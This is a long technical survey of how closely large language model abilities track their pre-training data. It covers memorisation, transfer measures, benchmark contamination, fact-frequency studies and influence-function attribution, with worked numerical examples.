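# How closely language model abilities follow their pre-training data

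## What it means for an ability to be local or general

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It gains most of its abilities in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, when it repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a corpus, the text its developers have gathered for it. The corpus includes arithmetic, recipes, court judgments, computer programs and gossip, and a large model can do something useful with nearly all of it. Researchers disagree about how far the model's abilities extend beyond that text.

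An ability is *local* if it works only on inputs close to examples in the training data, and *general* if it also works on tasks, forms or subjects that the data did not contain. The difference affects what a developer can expect from a model in untested situations, and whether improving a weak skill requires more examples of that skill or just more good text.

### Learning from the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the corpus, it receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program scores this output against the token that comes next, which is called the label. The text supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this self-supervision.

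The score is the cross-entropy loss, which for one position is

L = −ln p(true next token).

In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. A model that gave "all" a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.11. If the next word is "that", the original model's loss is about 2.53. The training program averages the loss over many positions, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called parameters) to lower that average.

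This procedure does not determine how the model arrives at a good probability. Suppose the corpus contains the line "48 + 35 = 83". A model can predict the last token because it has stored the line, or because its weights carry out something like addition. It can also combine the two, for example by storing the answer's rough size and computing its final digit. The loss on that line is the same in every case, so telling these methods apart requires testing the model on a sum that is missing from the corpus.

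A model can produce a correct output without having memorised it, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation accordingly. It counts text as memorised only to the extent that the trained model predicts it better than a reference model, which is larger and has much wider training. For example, if the trained model gives a sentence probability 1/2 and the reference model gives it 1/16, the trained model has memorised 3 bits of it. Morris and colleagues first trained models on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached that capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less of individual samples and learned reusable patterns instead.

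If the figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter holds for larger models, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training corpus may be 7 terabytes. It therefore cannot reach low loss on the whole corpus by memorizing alone, and must also learn patterns it can reuse. But a reusable pattern can still be narrow, such as the layout of a weather report, which helps only with other weather reports.

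### Frequency, form and subject

An ability may be local by frequency, meaning the model performs well only where its training data contains many examples. A model whose factual recall is local in this way can name the capital of France but fails on questions about a provincial town that few web pages mention.

An ability is local by form when it works only in the wording, order or language of the training material. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested one model on a set of facts at different points in its training, using several question formats. The model could complete sentences about the facts by 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions by 99,000, but it could verify statements about them only in a later stage of pre-training.

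An ability is local by subject if it does not transfer from one field to another. For example, a tax accountant who catches every inconsistency in a ledger may sign a phone contract without noticing that two clauses conflict. A language model's ability is local in the same way if the model gets better at mathematics without getting better at diagnosing patients.

A single failure rarely shows which of these factors caused it. A medical question in Icelandic, for example, is both rare and unfamiliar in form, so an experimenter has to vary one factor while holding the other two constant. A model can also be general in one respect and local in another. For example, it may answer a question correctly however it is phrased, but only if the question is about someone famous.

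### A measure of transfer

Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on data for another. A simple ratio expresses how much of it there is:

T = (score after training on source data − baseline) / (score after training on target data − baseline).

All the scores come from the same test. Suppose a model scores 20 on a chemistry test. Extra training on physics, the source, raises the score to 30, while the same amount of training on chemistry, the target, would instead raise it to 60. Then T = (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, so the physics data produced a quarter of the gain that the chemistry data would have. A T of 1 means that the source data raised the score as much as the target data would have. A T of 0 means that the source data left the score unchanged, and a negative T means that it lowered the score.

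T can also be calculated from published scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) gave further training to Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, and tested it on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems told as stories. The baseline was 66.0%. Training on other MuSR questions raised the score to 87.3%, and training on examples with similar topics raised it to 68.6%. T is therefore about 0.12, but the scores have standard errors of two to three points, so it may well be zero.

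A ratio misleads when its denominator is small, so any index built as a ratio should be reported with the raw scores. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a relative of T called the Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. One model that they trained only on mathematics reached +741.5 on other kinds of reasoning, but its average mathematics score had risen only from 27.7 to 32.3. Nearly all of the gain in other reasoning came from one of the four benchmarks, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Scores on two of the other three fell.

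### How the test changes the answer

A tester can ask a model a question with no examples, or put a few solved examples in the prompt first. Learning a task from such examples is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which changes the weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

A model's score can differ greatly depending on whether the prompt includes solved examples. Without them, a base model (one fresh from pre-training) may respond to a question with another question, because on many web pages one question follows another. Its low score then reflects the prompt's format. Adding solved examples fixes much of this problem. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can help, which suggests that examples mainly show the model what kind of output the task requires.

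Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much familiarity with a task can distort comparisons between models. They took 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones of equal training compute by 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data, the lead shrank to about half a point on each. In a second experiment, they took two benchmarks on which newer models had no lead and rewrote the questions as multiple choice, and a lead appeared. This was apparently because the newer models had seen more multiple choice, with the content of the questions mattering little.

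One objection is that the mathematics set held about 600,000 examples, enough to teach a model a good deal, so the score after fine-tuning partly reflects how readily the model learns rather than what it could already do. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a lighter form of training. They applied reinforcement learning (the model's own attempts receive scores, and training makes the better ones more likely), first on a single labelled question and then on the test questions themselves, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. This almost closed an average gap of 27 points between a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its fine-tuned versions. Models trained on the output of a stronger model kept a lead, so task familiarity did not explain all of the differences.

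Prompting and fine-tuning can also give different results when used to teach a model something new. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used a dataset by Berglund and colleagues, with sentences that name an invented celebrity and then describe the person. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to pick the name that fits a description. The model was nearly always right when all the sentences were in the prompt, but nearly always wrong when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did better than prompting on artificial grammars, provided the test strings came from the grammar the model had learned. A statement that a model "can" or "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete without a description of the test.

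### How far is far?

Researchers often describe a test as "outside the training distribution", meaning that its questions come from a different kind of source than the training examples. The phrase means little without a measure of how far the test is from the training data. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that generalisation is a matter of degree, and that people who treat it as a yes-or-no property end up misunderstanding each other.

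Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, do state a measure, the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases, and it ranges from 0 to 1. To use invented numbers again, if the training data are 90% addition and 10% subtraction and the test data are half of each, the distance is 0.4.

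The main experiment trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another shifted the whole string one position to the left. The models were trained on three of the four two-step combinations and got those 100% right. They got 0.01% right on the fourth, although they had been trained on its steps separately.

Total variation doesn't measure how small that step was. The fourth combination never occurs in training, so its distance from the training data is 1, the maximum, and a physics exam would be at the same distance. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on test error that rises with the distance, but at distances of one half or more the limit is at least as large as the worst possible error, so it is uninformative. Their separation of distance into task, length and format is probably more useful in practice.

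Other groups control one feature directly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true novelty is hard to define for a model trained on a huge corpus, so it trains a small model on clean, machine-written stories and varies the share of words that contain a typo. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares the reasoning steps used in different subjects. It finds that mathematics and programming use similar steps, while knowledge-heavy subjects differ more, so transferring a skill from mathematics to programming is weaker evidence of generality than it seems.

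The distance between two kinds of data can also depend on direction. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), one model lost 44.2 points when it was trained on small puzzle grids and tested on large ones, and 13.6 points when it was trained on large grids and tested on small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) allow for this by measuring closeness in one direction, as an amount of data. For a 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python code to learn from, earlier training on ordinary text helped as much as adding about a thousand times that amount of Python.

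### Contamination

All of this assumes that the tester knows what the model's training data contains. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in that data, makes a memorized answer look like one the model worked out.

To find test questions that have leaked into training data, developers match strings of characters, which catches exact copies but misses rewritten ones. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that share the logic of a test question but are worded differently. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its later training data. They found at least one such example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs of test problems and matching examples.

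Training on rewritten copies of some questions also improves scores on questions that were not copied. After Olmo 3 was trained on rewritten versions of half the MuSR questions, its score on the other half rose from 66.0% to 86.2%. The ratio above gives a T of about 0.95, compared with 0.12 for examples that only shared a topic. The score on a second set of detective puzzles did not change, and the group calls this pattern shallow generalisation. The evidence for it is weak, because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles from the start. With MBPP, the gains did extend to a separate programming benchmark, where the score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. How widely the gains from contamination extend evidently varies with the material.

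### Two hypotheses

According to the locality hypothesis, pre-training produces a very large collection of narrow abilities, and a model seems general because its corpus covers so much. According to the generality hypothesis, pre-training on varied text produces procedures that also work where the corpus has no examples. Published positions fall at many points between the two.

| Evidence | If abilities are mostly local | If abilities are mostly general |
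|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and facts in the corpus | Accuracy follows the counts closely | Counts matter little once the underlying skill is common |
| Tracing outputs to documents | A few close matches account for each answer | Many documents on unrelated topics share the credit |
| Familiar tasks with altered rules | Scores collapse | Scores dip slightly |
| Facts taught in one form | The model gives them back only in that form | Any form of question works |
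| Subjects left out of the corpus | The matching ability is missing | Other text makes up much of the loss |
| Code or artificial data added | T is near zero in other fields | T is clearly above zero |
| Larger models, longer training | More stored examples | A change to procedures that handle unseen cases |
| Further training | It sharpens only skills that the corpus supplied | It extends to tasks far from the corpus |
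| Frontier models | Strength follows the supply of data | Models solve problems of kinds the corpus lacks |

Some of these tests are less decisive than they look. A model can't work out a stranger's birthplace, so it must have seen the fact in its training data, and a strong effect of frequency on such questions is compatible with either hypothesis. Measurement errors can also distort the results. Most often, either a filter misses copies of test questions in the training data, which makes abilities look more general than they are, or the test uses an unfamiliar format, which makes them look more local.

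## How well word and fact counts in the corpus predict performance

If a model's abilities depend on how often material appears in its pre-training data, it should answer a question more accurately the more often its corpus covers the subject. Anyone who has the corpus can check this by counting, without training a model. Few developers publish their corpora, so most of this work uses a handful of open models: GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, trained on the Pile corpus; BLOOM, trained on the ROOTS corpus; and the OLMo family.

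### Counting and fitting

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard method in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question in a trivia test, they picked out the main entity in the question and the one in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. They then counted the documents that mention both, using a program that links names to encyclopedia entries. The program took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. They gave the models the questions with a few solved examples but no reference text, grouped the questions by number of matching documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), and compared the average accuracy of the groups.

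The bins widen by a factor of ten because one more document probably matters far more to a fact that has three than to a fact that has 30,000. The simplest way to summarize the result is a straight line against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(count).

Take some invented results. A model answers 20% of questions correctly when the corpus has 10 matching documents, 31% when it has 100, 39% when it has 1,000 and 50% when it has 10,000. The logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the best-fitting line is

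accuracy = 10.5 + 9.8 × log₁₀(count).

Each tenfold increase in documents adds 9.8 points, and each doubling adds about 3. For a fact with 300 documents, the line gives 34.8%.

This line explains 99.6% of the variance among the four averages. But each question is answered either right or wrong, and if the bins hold equal numbers of questions, the line explains only about 5% of the variance among individual questions. A count can therefore be a poor guide to the result on any one question even when it predicts the average over a thousand questions very well.

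The method has two other weaknesses. First, it excludes questions with no matching documents, because zero has no logarithm. Kandpal and colleagues discarded these questions because they thought the linking program had probably missed a mention. That is sensible, but it removes the questions needed to test whether a model can answer without having seen an example. Second, a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the group checked matching documents for 300 questions by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

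### The first studies

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus. They asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and compared its accuracy when the first number was among the most common 10% with its accuracy when it was among the least common 10%. With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% right overall, and the gap between the two groups was 77.6 points. For addition it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so a model with a general procedure for multiplying should not show such a gap. But small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, and the comparison does not separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty.

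Kandpal and colleagues found that the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 pre-training documents matched the question, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. The group extended this trend and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply a missing name when given the original passage leading up to it, either alone or followed by a question. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when the researchers asked plain questions, in different wordings and in both directions, the same models failed on 25–33% of the facts if they had to answer without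 reasoning first. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. This suggests that rarity matters in these models mainly because it makes a stored fact harder to retrieve. When allowed to reason first, the models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, studied tasks with a fixed rule, where the probability of the answer should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did better on more common tasks, correctly translating 42% of sentences into the common version of Pig Latin and 23% into a rare version that is no more complicated. Because the two versions are matched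 for complexity, this is better evidence than the multiplication result. The cipher result is more ambiguous, because the model could have a general rule but apply it unreliably, and use its knowledge of English to correct its errors when the answer is a likely sentence, as a person solving a cipher would.

### Recall, translation and reasoning

Each of these studies used its own measure, so they cannot show whether some kinds of task depend on the corpus more than others. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) applied one measure to four tasks: translation from European languages, trivia questions (TriviaQA), the MMLU exam and the GSM8K mathematics problems. They mainly tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

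The researchers counted pairs of short phrases (n-grams, where n is the number of words), one from the question and one from the answer, that a separate model rated as close in meaning. For each pair, they divided the number of documents containing both phrases by the number of times the question phrase occurs. If "Eiffel Tower" occurs 1,000 times and 400 documents contain it together with "Paris", the result is 0.4. They then ranked the pairs in a test by this figure and by the probability the language model gave the answer phrase, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

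| Task | Correlation with corpus counts | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Above 0.35 at its strongest | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | Above 0.25 at its strongest | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning questions | Generally weaker | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that the Pile lacks |
| GSM8K | Not significant | Agreement with the counts weakens |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorization to recall facts and on generalization to reason. The claim about recalling facts is well supported. The largest Pythia model answered 28.7% of trivia questions correctly when they reworded the prompt to look more like text in the Pile, and 23.2% with a prompt that looked less like it. On GSM8K, a math benchmark, the model scored 2.7% and 2.8% with the two prompts.

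The measure treats a lack of correlation as generalization, but a model that produced nonsense would also show no correlation. Pythia models solve fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so their results there reveal little about how a competent model reasons. The translation result is more informative because the larger models can translate to some extent. Their translations improved with the number of matching phrase pairs in the corpus, even though the probabilities they assigned did not follow the corpus counts. We would expect this pattern from a skill that needs plenty of relevant text to develop and then works on new sentences.

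Having seen a sentence in pre-training also seems to help a model less when the task is to judge that sentence. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested models on questions about cause and effect, using sentences from the corpus and paraphrases of them. The models did no better on the original sentences.

### Matching a whole corpus to a test

Counts for single facts leave open how much the overall make-up of a corpus matters. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained their own models from scratch with a fixed recipe and varied the corpus. They measured the match between a corpus and a test by word-level cross-entropy:

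H = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is a word's share of the test and P(w) is its share of the corpus. Suppose that a test consists of the words "heat" and "metal" in equal parts. If each makes up one word in 1,024 of the corpus, H is 10 bits. If each makes up one in 512, H is 9 bits. A lower figure means that the corpus uses the test's vocabulary more often. Word order plays no part in it.

The group trained models of three sizes, the largest with 3.36 billion parameters, on up to four collections of web text. At the largest size they compared three corpora on eight tests, and on every test lower cross-entropy went with higher accuracy. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, C4 beat two newer corpora that researchers generally regard as better, and its vocabulary was also closer to those tests. This evidence is limited, because three corpora allow only six possible rankings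 and these three also differ in subject and style.

Kim and colleagues therefore changed the match within a single corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM, one of the newer collections, by how well each fitted the combined vocabulary of seven tests. They kept the best-fitting 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose almost linearly as cross-entropy fell, by about 14 points per bit (r = −0.997, over five levels of selection). In FineWeb-Edu, the other newer collection, the slope was about 8 points per bit. The selections changed cross-entropy by only a fraction of a bit, so the gains were modest. In a matched pair of runs, the model trained on the strictest DCLM selection scored 4.13 points higher than the one trained on a random selection. When the group removed documents that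 shared a run of 13 words with a test question, 3.40 points of the gain remained, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of it.

Only the seven targeted tests benefited. Four other tests showed no consistent improvement, although their vocabulary overlapped with that of the seven by 60%. Vocabulary may not have caused the benefit, because choosing documents that use the words of a science quiz also means choosing documents about science. The measure also could not rank the corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English.

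### What else goes with frequency

A close fit between count and accuracy does not show that the count is responsible, since common facts might also be easier. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by having people answer the same kind of questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and so did GPT-Neo models when given the relevant Wikipedia paragraph. The rare questions were therefore not harder in themselves, and the models had done badly on them because they lacked the information.

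A common fact also tends to appear in more wordings and under more names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) counted how often the corpus mentions an entity under any name and how often it uses the particular name in the question. The two counts rise together, so the group held one constant statistically while testing the other. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy then had a correlation of 0.14 with the entity's total count and 0.07 with the count of the particular name. Both correlations are small, as one would expect for single questions, but they suggest that mentions under one name help a model answer questions that use another. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency does not fully explain which facts a model learns and forgets, and that it also matters whether the text names an entity outright or refers to it by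 a pronoun or alias.

Test writers' choices can also distort the relationship between corpus counts and performance. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that the correct answer in multiple-choice tests is often less popular than the wrong ones. A model that prefers familiar names will lose marks on such questions even if it has learned the facts. That study measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which researchers often use when they have no access to a corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared page views with corpus counts for 2,000 entities and found a strong correlation, but the model's judgements of popularity followed the corpus counts more closely.

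The best way to address all of these problems at once is to change the counts and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy dropped most on the questions that had many matching documents. However, the change was crude because it removed about 30% of the corpus.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took OLMo 2 models early in pre-training, found facts that a model had learned between one checkpoint and the next, and repeated that stretch of training with some documents replaced by unrelated ones. Replacing the documents that mentioned both entities in a fact, at most 4.7% of the text, lowered accuracy on those facts and barely changed accuracy on other facts. Moving such documents to an earlier point in training led the model to learn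 more of the facts early.

The counts do have a causal effect on performance, but they only partly explain it. After the swap, accuracy on the targeted facts was still 30.7 to 66.5 points above what a model would get by always guessing the most common answer. Some of this remaining accuracy may come from earlier stretches of training, which the researchers left unchanged, and some from documents that support a fact indirectly, which influence-based methods try to find. Accuracy fell to the guessing baseline only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either entity, up to 43.7% of the text.

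*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found similar remaining accuracy in a model trained first on English and then on Persian. Without the Persian sentences about the tested entities, the model's accuracy in Persian fell from 96% to 48% on capitals and from 92% to 52% on continents. The test has only six continents, so guessing probably explains part of the 52%.

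### From word probabilities to correct answers

Simple statistics fit a model's behaviour best when the thing to be predicted is the probability of a word instead of the correctness of an answer. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included two architectures besides the transformer, the usual design for language models. At each checkpoint they recorded the probability that the model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences from outside its training data. They then predicted the logarithms of these probabilities from three quantities:

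- how common the word is in the corpus
- how probable the word is after the four words before it, according to counts in the corpus (its 5-gram probability)
- how close the word is in meaning to the rest of its context.

At the best point in training, these three numbers and a constant explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model, even though language models have millions or billions of parameters. That point comes early, when the model has learned little more than which words are common. The fit then drops, leaving a good part of the variance unexplained in more capable models. It drops most in the largest models, as they begin to outperform smaller ones on standard tests, but never falls below 50% after the first steps of training.

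Even a very good fit to word probabilities would not carry over to reasoning tasks, because a correct answer depends on a small difference between two candidates. Word probabilities vary much more widely, and much of that variance is between common and rare words. Suppose that the natural logarithms of the probabilities have a standard deviation of 4, and that the three quantities explain 90% of the variance. The remaining errors then have a standard deviation of 4 × √0.1, or about 1.3. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, their logarithms differ by only 0.7, which is well within the error. A prediction that is excellent by the usual standard could therefore still pick the wrong answer about half the time.

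This problem is worse in written solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the words are in phrases like "so we have", which phrase counts predict well, but the answer depends on a few numbers. Getting one of them wrong makes the answer wrong but barely changes the average fit over all the words. Kim and colleagues' measure failed on arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues found no correlation on GSM8K. Both results are consistent with this explanation, although Wang and colleagues' models were too weak at mathematics to settle the matter. GPT-4's trouble with unlikely answers shows that word frequency can still affect a model's reasoning.

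### How a frequency habit gives way

A task on which the more frequent answer is often wrong can show whether a model eventually stops relying on counts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the name mentioned more often will get this wrong. Across all countries, this strategy works fairly well because larger countries also tend to get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and count).

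At each checkpoint, the group predicted the model's choices from the ratio of the two countries' counts so far, the order of their names in the question, and the ratio of the countries' true areas. They then removed each factor in turn and used the drop in predictive accuracy to measure how closely the model's choices followed it.

Small models with 163 million parameters went through three phases. They first picked the more frequent name, then the name in a certain position, and finally the right answer. The frequency phase peaked around step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Models of this size never learned the comparison from natural text alone, so the researchers added sentences that stated correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the models stayed in the position phase. With 0.1%, they began to choose according to the true areas at about step 2,500. With 1%,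 they skipped the position phase and began choosing by true area within the first 1,000 steps.

Chan and colleagues also changed the counts. When they chose natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker, and it nearly vanished when they also balanced the added sentences. The models also learned the right answers sooner. This is direct evidence that uneven counts produce this phase, though the group notes that selecting text to balance the countries also changes what the text is about.

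The larger OLMo 2 models, which were trained only on natural text, went through the phases in the same order. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never got past the position phase. The 13-billion model began to follow the true areas after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. The group then tested the 32-billion model on nine kinds of comparison, asking for the larger entity and for the smaller one in each. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency explained its choices best in 15 of the 18 cases. Eight of those 15 asked for the smaller entity, where picking the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the early choices did not reflect partial knowledge.

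Late in training, the small models still somewhat favored the country with more mentions in the corpus, and they were more accurate when that country was the right answer.

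## Tracing an ability to the documents that support it

Nadkarni and colleagues had to retrain a model to find out what a set of documents had contributed to it. With training-data attribution, researchers try to estimate this from the finished model. The method gives each training document a score for its effect on a chosen output, such as the answer to one question. A document can score highly even if it shares no names or phrases with the question, so attribution may find indirect support that corpus counts miss.

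### How an influence function works

*Concept Influence* (2026) defines a training example's influence as the extent to which giving it more or less weight changes the model's output. To measure this exactly for one document, a researcher would have to train the model again without it, and nobody can do that for each of a billion documents. An influence function approximates the result. In the form used by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, it is

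I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- z is a training document, and q is the query, usually a question together with its answer.
- L is the loss, so L(q) is high when the model gives the answer a low probability.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss on z changes as that weight changes.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns a document's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move.
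- The ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up.

A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on q, so z supports the answer.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which it uses to predict 100 numbers, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the average, say 5, and H is 1. For a query of 8 the gradient is 5 − 8 = −3, and for a training number of 9 it is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence is (−3) × (−4) = 12. The 9 is one hundredth of the data, so the formula predicts that removing it would raise the loss on the query by 0.12. The actual rise after retraining without it is 0.122. A training number of 2 has an influence of −9 because it pulls the prediction away from 8.

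For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers replace it with something smaller. The crudest method, GradSim, ignores H and compares gradients directly. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. TrackStar, by Tyler Chang and colleagues, first projects each gradient onto a much shorter list of numbers, roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then uses the correlations among these short gradients in place of H, and scales every gradient to the same magnitude so that a few very large ones don't dominate the ranking.

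The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in large networks. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual fixes change what the score measures, so it no longer quite matches the effect of removing a document.

### Facts and procedures

The best-known result from this method is a contrast between facts and reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pre-training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line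 through two points for both.

The answers to factual questions often appeared in the most influential documents. The group searched the top 500 documents (the top 0.01%) for each question and found the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Some of the missing answers were in lower-ranked documents in the sample, where a partial search found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

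Documents that ranked highly for the slope questions often showed a method for calculating a slope, as a formula or in code. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Documents with such a method appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

The same documents also tended to matter for every question of a given type. A document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on another with different numbers, whereas most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. To check whether similar wording alone explained this, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation, which is good evidence that the models learned something that applies across different numbers. But influence scores were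 mostly uncorrelated between different types of reasoning question, so the result isn't evidence of one general skill of mathematical reasoning.

Another of the group's arguments is weaker. Individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer, which the group took as a sign that the models generalise from a broader set of documents when reasoning. But if thousands of documents show the same step, removing any one of them will change little, whether the model has extracted a rule or stored many separate cases. In the larger model, the top documents also held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, which suggests the opposite, though the group suspects that noise may explain it.

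Ruis and colleagues also note that their sample may have missed the documents that matter most for reasoning, if those documents are very rare. They consider this unlikely for simple arithmetic, since the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant. That seems right for sums and slopes, but the concern would be more serious for an unusual kind of problem.

### Checking the scores by retraining

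An influence score is only useful if it picks out documents the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with small GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once on the full corpus and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They then kept the test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

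For grammar, the results depended on the pattern. With the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target pattern when it was a phrase like "there are few", but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive such as "himself". Many of the sentences without the target pattern were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct.

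Tracing worked less well for facts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for a fact named both of its entities, such as Paris and France, and 66% named just one. Since very few sentences name both, 19% is still far better than chance. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a place name followed by a date. The researchers attributed this to rescaling the gradients, which inflates the scores of very short texts.

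This complicates what Ruis and colleagues found about factual questions. A model may answer a factual question partly from sentences that state the fact and partly from general associations with one of the names. The small models in the retraining test may rely on such associations more than a 35-billion-parameter model does. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test mathematical reasoning, so their experiment does not bear on what Ruis and colleagues found about procedural knowledge.

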